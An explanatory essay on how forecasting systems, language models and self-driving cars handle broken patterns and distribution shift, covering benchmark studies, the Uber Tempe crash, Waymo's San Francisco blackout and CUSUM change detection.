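Learned models also depend on physics-based ones for most of their training data and for the starting conditions of each forecast, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out. ECMWF's May upgrade improved the physics-based system that prepares these starting conditions, but the new inputs made the existing versions of AIFS perform worse, according to ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*. This covariate shift came from a change in how ECMWF estimated the weather, not in the weather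 itself. ECMWF knew about the shift in advance, so its researchers could use five months of data from the new system to adapt AIFS before the switch.

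## What do language models do when a familiar pattern is altered?

Language models learn from so much text that few prompts are completely new to them. A prompt can cause more trouble when it closely resembles something common in that text but differs in one detail that changes the right answer. The model may then give the usual continuation, because training mostly rewarded it.

### How training favours the usual continuation

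A language model learns by reducing its log loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Suppose the words "Absence makes the heart grow" appear 1,000 times in the training data, 990 times before "fonder" and 10 times before "heavy". A model that gives the two endings 99% and 1% has an average loss of 0.056 (using natural logarithms), while one that gives each of them 50% has an average loss of 0.69. Training therefore moves the model towards giving "fonder" a probability of 99%.

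A language model achieves the lowest loss by giving each possible next word the right probability given all the preceding text, not by always choosing the most common word. If the preceding text includes a request for a version that ends in "heavy", a good predictor should give "heavy" a high probability. But a model can learn this only from examples in which such requests changed what came next, and ordinary writing contains few of them. Developers add many more when they later train chatbots on instructions and good responses.

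Patterns inside the prompt also affect the prediction. Most language models use attention, an operation that lets the model draw on information from earlier positions when it processes the current one. An attention head is one unit that performs this operation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of heads, called induction heads, that complete repeated patterns. The process has two steps, which *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) sets out:

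1. A head in an earlier layer labels each position with the token just before it.
2. A head in a later layer searches for an earlier position whose label matches the current token, and raises the probability of the token found there.

In the sequence A B A B A, the current token is the last A. Each earlier B has the label A, so the second head finds the Bs and makes B more likely to come next. This works even for repeated sequences of random tokens, which the model can't have learned from its training text. The result resembles a seasonal naive forecast.

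Models can copy meaning as well as exact tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that the attention heads that copy individual tokens are separate from those that copy whole words or concepts, which also help translate single words. When they disabled the token-copying heads, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

An induction head raises the probability of B whether or not the pattern is about to end. If the prompt requires a break in the pattern, some other part of the model has to outweigh the head's effect.

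### Asking for a break in the pattern

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Eleven of the 99 entries won prizes. In one winning task, Pattern Match Suppression, the instruction was to generate six symbols alternating between A and B "but ending unexpectedly". The prompt supplied A, B, A, B, A, and the model had to choose A or B as the last symbol. The right answer is A, because B would continue the pattern. The task had 1,428 examples of this kind, and people who checked a sample agreed with the official answers every time.

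Guessing would give a score of about 50%, yet nearly all the larger models scored zero, which is possible only if a model recognises the pattern and continues it every time. The exceptions were two versions of GPT-4 and some GPT-3 models with further training. In most model families the smallest version scored above zero, possibly because it was worse at picking up the alternation.

Three other winning tasks set the prompt against text that the model had probably memorised:

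- Memo Trap asked for a quotation with an unusual ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy".
- Redefine gave a familiar symbol a new value, for example by setting π to 462 and asking for its first digit.
- Resisting Correction asked the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake.

On Memo Trap, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On Resisting Correction, performance declined more steeply with model size in some families that had extra training in following instructions. So that training didn't always teach a model to follow an instruction that conflicted with a familiar pattern.

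*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of the 11 tasks, performance fell as models grew, then rose again in still larger models. When the prompt included one worked example, performance on every task either followed this U-shape or stayed flat. An example gives the model a better pattern to copy, but whoever writes it has to know in advance which mistake to guard against.

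These scores come from models released in 2023 or earlier, so they don't show how often a model from 2026 makes the same mistakes. The first task also has a weakness that McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, since "unexpectedly" doesn't specify which surprise the model should produce. But the conflict they identified doesn't depend on a particular model. Any model trained to predict text will assign a high probability to the usual continuation of a familiar phrase, and a user can always ask for a different one.

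### An irrelevant fact

Mathematical word problems allow a similar test, because a small change in the wording can leave the solution the same. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates and filled each with 50 different combinations of names and numbers. In another version they added a statement that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

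In one of these questions, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
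| Gemma2-27b | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers made little difference to the strongest models. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops in that column are not significant under another set of statistical assumptions. The irrelevant statement lowered scores far more. In another test, the prompt included eight worked solutions to the same question, with different numbers and without the irrelevant statement. Several models did no better, though some weaker models improved considerably.

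School problems seldom include useless numbers, so subtracting the five kiwis follows a habit that usually works. The added statement creates something like a concept shift, because a familiar kind of sentence now calls for a different response. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data rather than reason formally. The results for the weaker models fit this conclusion well. But o1-preview ignored the irrelevant statement often enough to get 77% of the answers right, so it can't have been turning every number into a calculation.

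Some of the added statements could also mislead a person. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer counts everything bought, but o1-mini and o1-preview left out the donated items. This error may come from misinterpreting the question rather than from faulty arithmetic or logic.

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. The two o1 models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, lost fewer points than GPT-4o, so the size of the drop depends on how developers train a model.

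### Familiar tasks under other rules

Researchers can also keep the task and change one of its usual assumptions. For example, 25 + 36 is 61 in ordinary arithmetic but 62 in base 9, where the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared models' performance on familiar tasks and on counterfactual versions like this one. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the comparison covered 11 tasks and included GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2.

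The models did substantially worse on the altered versions, even when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. A separate check tested whether they understood the new condition. GPT-4 usually passed it, so misunderstanding the instructions can't explain most of its drop in performance.

In most cases, models still did better than chance on the altered version. A model that had only memorised the usual answers would not, so the results suggest a mixture of general skill and habit. The gap between scores on the usual and altered versions doesn't measure habit alone, because people also find base 9 harder than base 10. A fairer comparison would give both people and models some practice with the new rule first.

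### Taxi directions after one wrong turn

In these tests nobody could see exactly what the models had learned from their training text. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used a setting with a known answer, the street map of Manhattan. They generated routes through 4,580 intersections from the start and end points of real taxi rides, and wrote each route as a list of directions such as north or southeast. They then trained language-model architectures from scratch to predict the next direction, without giving them the map.

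The researchers compared three kinds of training route: the shortest path between two points, the shortest path after random changes to the length of each street (roughly like traffic), and a random walk. The model trained on shortest paths gave valid directions for 99% of new trips, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

The researchers then added detours. At each move, there was a fixed chance that they would replace the model's choice with a random legal turn. The map stayed the same, with no streets closed, and there was still a valid route to the destination after each detour. The table gives the share of routes that were valid.

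| Chance of a detour at each move | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-path training routes averaged about 40 moves, so a 1% chance of a detour at each move would put at least one detour in roughly a third of such routes. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour appears to have been enough to invalidate most of the routes in which one occurred.

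This was a covariate shift, because the street rules had not changed but the list of past turns no longer looked like any in the training data. A shortest path never contains a wrong turn, so the model trained on shortest paths had no examples of recovering from one. Random walks contain many pointless turns, and the model trained on them performed well until detours became very frequent. That model was also larger and had far more data than the shortest-path model, but size can't be the whole explanation, since the model trained on routes with traffic was just as large and did even worse than the shortest-path model.

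Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on artificial games continued to play legally after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. They also tested ordinary language models on seating puzzles for three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually accepted different further clues after each set.

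### A good map and a lost driver

Vafa and colleagues tried to draw a map from the routes the taxi models produced, to see what the models had learned. Even the random-walk model's map included impossible streets and would have needed flyovers. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the model's internal signals and reached a different conclusion, that the model contained a good map and used it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's current position from those signals at least 90% of the time. In a separate test on intersections held back from the analysis, they recovered the correct next intersection for 89% of legal moves. When they changed the signal for the current position, the model's next turn usually changed to suit the new position.

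The model sometimes failed to track the taxi's position on that map. The position signal became weak when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides but 5.4% of those in a test with more distant destinations. Once the signal was weak, interference from the signals for other intersections could lead the model to choose a turn that didn't exist at the taxi's real position.

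Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the correct position signal after every move. In a test with a 75% chance of a detour, the success rate rose from 63% to 72%. The improvement supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed.

The shortest-path model had a more basic problem, which was that it had never learned most of the map. Only 12.7% of intersections passed the same position test, and none of its rides succeeded under frequent detours. Similar failures can therefore have different causes, since the random-walk model's problem was keeping track of its position in unusual situations.

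This changes what Vafa and colleagues' result means for today's models. Neither a wrong route nor near-perfect routes on ordinary trips can prove whether a model has an internal map. But the finding about training data has held up, since models trained on efficient routes did badly in both studies, and variety in the training routes helped.

### Orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a model can learn a physical law by predicting a sequence. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of the planets. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

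Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the model had learned this law, it should need only a few examples to predict forces in addition to positions. The researchers trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions.

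The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. Three of the formulas didn't include the distance. The same program recovered the correct law every time for a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

The comparison model had an advantage in this second test. A heavy planet and a light one at the same distance and speed follow nearly the same orbit, so recorded positions give little information about a planet's mass, although the force depends on it. This could explain some of the errors across many solar systems, but it is a weaker explanation for those in our own, where the model had received some of the true forces.

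Experiments with the game Othello suggest how a model can predict well without learning the full structure of the game. Models trained to reconstruct the board from the list of moves often got it wrong, but their boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Training a model to predict the next move does little to teach it to distinguish two boards that permit the same moves. This doesn't affect ordinary play, but it matters when someone asks a new question about the board.

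The orbit model's failure shows that almost perfect predictions are weak evidence that a model has found the rule behind a sequence. Kepler could accurately predict the planets' positions decades before Newton explained them. The failure doesn't show that a large language model trained on physics textbooks would fail too, because the orbit model is small and was trained only on positions.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

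*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested models that write out their reasoning. It used four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step: the Tower of Hanoi, a checkers puzzle, a block-stacking puzzle and a river crossing. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

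The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, models without written reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had not reached their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned general problem-solving skills. They also reported that giving the models an explicit method for solving the puzzle didn't help.

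*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose acknowledgements credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, raised three objections:

- **Output limits.** The tests required the full list of moves, and the longest lists may not fit. The main models could write at most about 64,000 tokens. If a move takes ten tokens, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, but the 1,023 moves for ten disks need only about 10,000. The limit can therefore explain failures on the tallest towers. It explains failures on shorter ones only if the reasoning used up most of the space.
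- **Unsolvable puzzles.** Some puzzles had no solution. In the river crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. The researchers used a boat for three people whenever there were more than three pairs. In the classic version of this puzzle, such a boat can take at most five pairs across, so with six pairs even a perfect solver would score zero.
- **Length and difficulty.** A long solution isn't necessarily hard to find. A simple rule produces every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while a short river crossing may require a lot of searching.

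The second objection is decisive for the puzzles it affects, so those results should not count. The first is only partly convincing, because the models' output started to shrink before it reached the limit. The reply treats this as a sign that models can take account of their own limits, but the output would also shrink if the models gave up early.

Both sides accept that the models failed to write out very long solutions without a mistake. Hou and colleagues later measured a similar collapse on repetitive tasks in GPT-5 and other models from 2025, so the difficulty was not limited to Apple's puzzles. The two sides disagree about whether such failures reveal a limit of reasoning. The reply suggests accepting other answers, such as a program that generates the moves. That would remove the length limit, but programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks, and a model might reproduce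 one from memory.

The dispute has limited bearing on how models handle a change of pattern, because an extra disk makes a familiar procedure longer without altering its rules. A model could pass this test and still continue an old pattern after the rules had changed.

### Games with unknown rules

A more direct way to test adaptation is to put a model in a situation whose rules it has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests for AI systems, did this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test is a set of interactive puzzle games without instructions. The player must try actions, observe their effects, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The games use no language and require no factual knowledge. In a preview version, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), each game had eight to ten levels, and every new level added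 to the rules.

People can solve all of the environments. When the Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. The Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the Anthropic model scored 30.16% in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, as the Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The 62.7% score depends on both the share of games the model finished and how many actions it took compared with people, so a model loses points if it finds the solution only after a long search. This matters in any practical use where trial and error takes time or money.

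Scores also depend on the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and passes its actions back. The 62.7% comes from the Foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's record of the game. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats a changed game description, or the removal of the game's images, as a different test even if the underlying game is the same. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't show progress over time, but it does suggest that much of the remaining difficulty lay in keeping track of what had already happened rather than in discovering the rules.

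The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months shows that AI systems built on language models can learn unfamiliar rules from experience. The cause of the improvement is less clear. Developers could train models on many similar games, which might help the models learn new games of that kind quickly without making them equally good at adapting elsewhere. Testing them on an unrelated set of environments would help show whether they have become better at adapting in general or mainly at this kind of game.

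ARC-AGI-3 is also easier in some ways than situations outside a game. A wrong move harms nobody, and players start without instructions, so they have a strong reason to explore, which the shop lacked on day 61. The games contain no famous phrases or standard word problems, so they don't test whether a model can avoid a familiar answer that has become wrong.

In a test closer to the shop's situation, a model would master a game, and then one rule would change without warning. The test would measure how many actions the model takes before it stops relying on the old rule.

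## What happened when self-driving cars met unplanned situations?

A model playing a puzzle game can try many moves before it finds the new rule, but a self-driving car may have only seconds to correct a wrong prediction that can kill someone. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software in an Uber test car failed to predict that a woman would walk into its lane. In San Francisco in 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis had a rule for traffic lights without power, but so many lights went dark that the company couldn't keep up with its cars' requests for help.

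### From a detected object to a predicted path

A driving system has to forecast where every nearby road user will be over the next few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the Tempe crash, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how Uber's software made these forecasts:

1. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detected an object.
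2. The software classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.
3. It gave the object a goal typical of its class and location. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of driving along that lane.
4. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, to produce possible paths.

If one of these paths crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or steering.

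The tracking history alone is enough for a simple forecast. If an object at position p keeps moving at a constant velocity v, it will be at p + hv after h seconds. Calculating v requires at least two recorded positions. Including the object's goal improves the forecast when the object is about to turn, such as a car following a bend, but it also adds an assumption about how objects of that class behave.

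### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, the Uber car was driving itself at about 45 mph with a safety operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
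| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions, so it usually predicted that she would stay still. When it kept one class long enough to start a new history of her positions, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, although she was walking across it. When it detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it still predicted a bicycle moving along the car's lane.

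Her actual path was easy to extrapolate. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the edge of the median. Based on the lane widths, the middle of the car's lane was about 40 feet from that edge, so she covered roughly 30 feet in 5.6 seconds, or 5.4 feet per second. If she walked at a steady pace, a straight line through her first few positions would have led into the car's lane. An error of 1 foot per second in her speed would have moved the forecast by less than 6 feet, still within that lane.

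The software also did not assign a goal of crossing the street to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. However, the NTSB notes that it could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. A stable classification might therefore have been enough to predict the crossing.

Uber should have expected people to cross outside crosswalks. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered this, and the company trained them for it. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. But the prediction rules made no use of that experience, and more trips under the same rules would not have changed that.

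### The brakes and the operator

Even with a poor prediction, the brakes or the operator could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 138 feet to stop from 44.7 mph, so it could have stopped in time if the software had predicted the crossing a little over two seconds before impact.

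At 1.2 seconds it was too late for that. The software then held back the brakes for one second without warning the operator. Uber had added this delay to prevent hard stops for false alarms. When the second ended, the braking that the system was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s² for the whole 1.2 seconds, it would have hit her at about 18 mph.

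The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off during automated driving because it and Uber's system could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but it suggests that emergency braking could probably have prevented the crash even that late.

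The operator looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash while her phone streamed a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. The Tempe crash is a clear example of failed path prediction, but that failure alone did not cause the death.

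Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's classification changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked without the delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so the simulation doesn't show how the new version would handle a different surprise.

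Waymo had a milder failure of path prediction. According to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025), the company recalled 444 cars in February 2024 after two minor collisions because its software could mispredict the movement of a towed vehicle. A towed vehicle goes where the tow truck pulls it, so the usual assumptions about how vehicles move can be wrong.

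### A city full of dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). However, the requests created a backlog, and some cars stood waiting at intersections.

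According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for about five hours. Requests then rose far above normal, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

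After a hearing, the county transportation authority reported that workers had to retrieve cars at least 63 times and that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services (SFCTA, 2026). One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The number of retrievals fits the remaining 4%. The authority also mentions more than 1,500 stalled cars, but this appears to be the number of stops. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold.

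A rule that works for one signal can fail across a city. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), and about 70 remote workers on duty at any time, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Suppose each car needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average 25 cars need help at once, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 70 workers are practically always enough. Now suppose 800 of the cars are among dark signals and each needs help 10% of the time. Those cars alone make 80 requests at once on average, so a queue forms and keeps growing.

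Each car's rule covered the situation it was in, but Waymo had not planned for so many cars needing help at the same time. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The cars also got in each other's way. According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, such a jam may be difficult to clear if the company treats each car as independent.

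CBS News also reports that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed. Waymo doesn't mention this in its filing and blames the number of requests. The cause matters because extra remote workers could shorten a queue but couldn't help cars that had no connection.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. These changes address another blackout. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Cyprus Mail that regulators should also require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

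### Floods, roadworks and school buses

Several investigations and recalls in 2026 concerned situations that are rare on any one trip but certain to occur somewhere in a large fleet. In April, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road. The company recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow down for standing water but not stop (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026).

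Another Waymo recall covered 3,871 cars that could enter freeway sections closed for construction. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents. On 17 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones on Highway 101, citing an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo then paused its freeway driving across the country (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

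A repair can fail even when developers know the problem. Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights, sometimes after first stopping. The company said it had finished installing a software fix in November 2025. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the fix, according to CNA's *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency is still looking for the causes, so we can't tell whether the cars failed to recognise the signals or wrongly predicted that it was safe to go.

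Sometimes a car has no past positions from which to predict someone's path. In January 2026, a child ran into the road in Santa Monica from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Waymo, as reported by Motor1, its car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before hitting them. NHTSA is investigating the collision. The software in Tempe had more than five seconds of positions and discarded most of them, whereas Waymo's car had no earlier positions of the child. A car can prepare for such a case only by slowing down where someone might be hidden.

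### How safe are the cars overall?

These failures occurred over a very large amount of driving. Waymo says its cars have 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 91% fewer with serious injuries, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo recalls 1,200 self-driving cars following minor collisions* reported an earlier company figure of 81% fewer collisions with injuries, based on 50 million miles. These figures depend on which human driving Waymo uses for comparison. If they are roughly right, the rare failures have so far done much less harm than the cars have prevented on ordinary trips.

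However, a good average is little help in predicting the next rare event. Uber's earlier record gave little sign of the Tempe crash. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Even 50,000 trips without a death would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one death in about 17,000 trips.

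Crash rates also leave out some of the harm. The ambulance's 40-minute delay in San Francisco wouldn't appear in Waymo's injury figures, because no car hit anyone. A blackout affects hundreds of cars on the same evening, so the company's 100 million miles of driving may include very few separate blackouts.

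## How soon can a system tell that a pattern has broken?

On the evening of day 61, the shop compares its sales with the forecast. The road closure puts sales 6 below the forecast on average, which is two standard deviations of the ordinary noise. But a shortfall at least that large happens on about one ordinary day in 44, so a shop that checked every evening would see one roughly eight times a year with nothing wrong.

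### One odd day or a lasting change?

Even if the cause isn't ordinary noise, it could be over by tomorrow. The table shows the average forecast errors for three causes that look the same on the first evening.

| Cause | Day 61 | Day 62 | Day 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A burst pipe keeps customers away for one day | −6 | +4.8 | 0 |
| A bad day whose effect fades at the shop's usual rate | −6 | 0 | 0 |
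| Road closure | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The +4.8 comes from the forecast. After sales of 94, the model expects 95.2, but without the burst pipe the shop sells 100 again.

Chen and Liu studied four types of outlier, including the lasting level shift, in *Forecasting time series with outliers* (1993). They showed that when an outlier is near the forecast origin, statistical tests may not be able to identify its type because there are too few later readings. They saw this as a reason to combine forecasts with human judgement. For example, a shopkeeper who has seen the barriers go up can adjust the forecast without waiting for day 63.

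Without such knowledge, the best guess depends on how common each cause is. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a reading equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reading under one cause divided by its probability under the other. The burst pipe and the closure make the first reading equally probable, so the ratio is 1. If one-day dips of this size are 20 times as common as lasting falls, the odds stay at 20 to 1 in favour of a dip.

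The second reading is far more informative. If day 62 is also 6 below forecast, that reading is about 650 times as probable under the closure as under the burst pipe, and the odds become about 33 to 1 in favour of the closure.

Ordinary noise takes longer to rule out. Suppose a lasting fall begins on one day in 1,000. Each reading 6 below forecast multiplies the odds of a lasting fall by 7.4. The odds are still 135 to 1 against after one such reading, 18 to 1 after two and 2.5 to 1 after three. After the fourth, they are 3 to 1 in favour.

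An old outlier can also hide a new break. Ledolter found in *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models* that an outlier well before the forecast origin hardly changes the forecasts but can make the prediction intervals much too wide. Suppose a coach party lifted the shop's sales to 160 on one of the first sixty days. The forecast would be 60 too low that day and 48 too high the next. If the shop left both errors in its records, it would estimate the noise at about 10 instead of 3, and the closure's daily error of 6 would look unremarkable. Chen and Liu therefore recommend estimating the effects of past outliers together with the model, and then using a more sensitive test near the forecast origin.

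### Adding up the evidence

The simplest alarm, the Shewhart chart, judges each reading by itself. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain that it discards useful information because it ignores earlier readings. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

1. Give each reading a score, the natural logarithm of how much more probable the reading is after the change than before it.
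2. Add the score to the total.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

For the closure, the score works out as −2 − (2/3) × the forecast error. It averages −2 on ordinary days and +2 after the closure. Here is a possible run with a threshold of 6.9:

| Day | Forecast error | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | +1 | −2.7 | 0 |
| 60 | −4 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
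| 61 | −5 | +1.3 | 2.0 |
| 62 | −8 | +3.3 | 5.3 |
| 63 | −3 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 64 | −7 | +2.7 | 8.0 |

The alarm comes on the fourth evening, although none of these errors would be extraordinary by itself. Without the reset in step 3, sixty ordinary days would have brought the total down to about −120, and the total would have taken two months of low sales to get back to zero.

The scores use forecast errors instead of sales because the basic test assumes independent readings. With raw sales, an ordinary run of bad days would count as strong evidence that the pattern had broken.

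### The price of fewer false alarms

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but delays detection. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings, too little to see on a chart. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but would have caused a false alarm at reading 112.

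With a threshold of h, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h readings, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes. The threshold of 6.9 is ln(1,000), so the shop can expect at least 1,000 days between false alarms. The total rises by an average of D a day after the change, so the delay is roughly

average delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / D

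D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one, a measure of how different they are. For normal errors with an unchanged spread, D is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. The closure shifts the errors by two standard deviations, so D is 2 and the delay is 6.9/2, or about 3.5 days. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 1.2 days.

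Xie and colleagues report a theorem that, in the limit of very rare false alarms, no test can have a shorter average delay than this formula gives. At one false alarm per 1,000 days, the formula is only a guide. The table compares it with the average delays of two tests, which I took from standard formulas for normal errors, not from a simulation.

| Fall in long-run mean | Average daily forecast error | Formula | CUSUM | Single-reading test |
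|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −6 | 3.5 days | 3.3 days | 7 days |
| 15 | −3 | 14 days | 10 days | 55 days |
| 7.5 | −1.5 | 55 days | 31 days | 208 days |
| 3 | −0.6 | 345 days | 112 days | 519 days |

Both tests average one false alarm per 1,000 days, and in each row the CUSUM uses scores designed for that exact fall. In the formula, halving the shift quadruples the delay. The CUSUM's actual delay grows less steeply, but detecting a fall of 3 still takes almost four months. The CUSUM's advantage over the single-reading test is largest for moderate shifts, which rarely produce a value that stands out on any one day.

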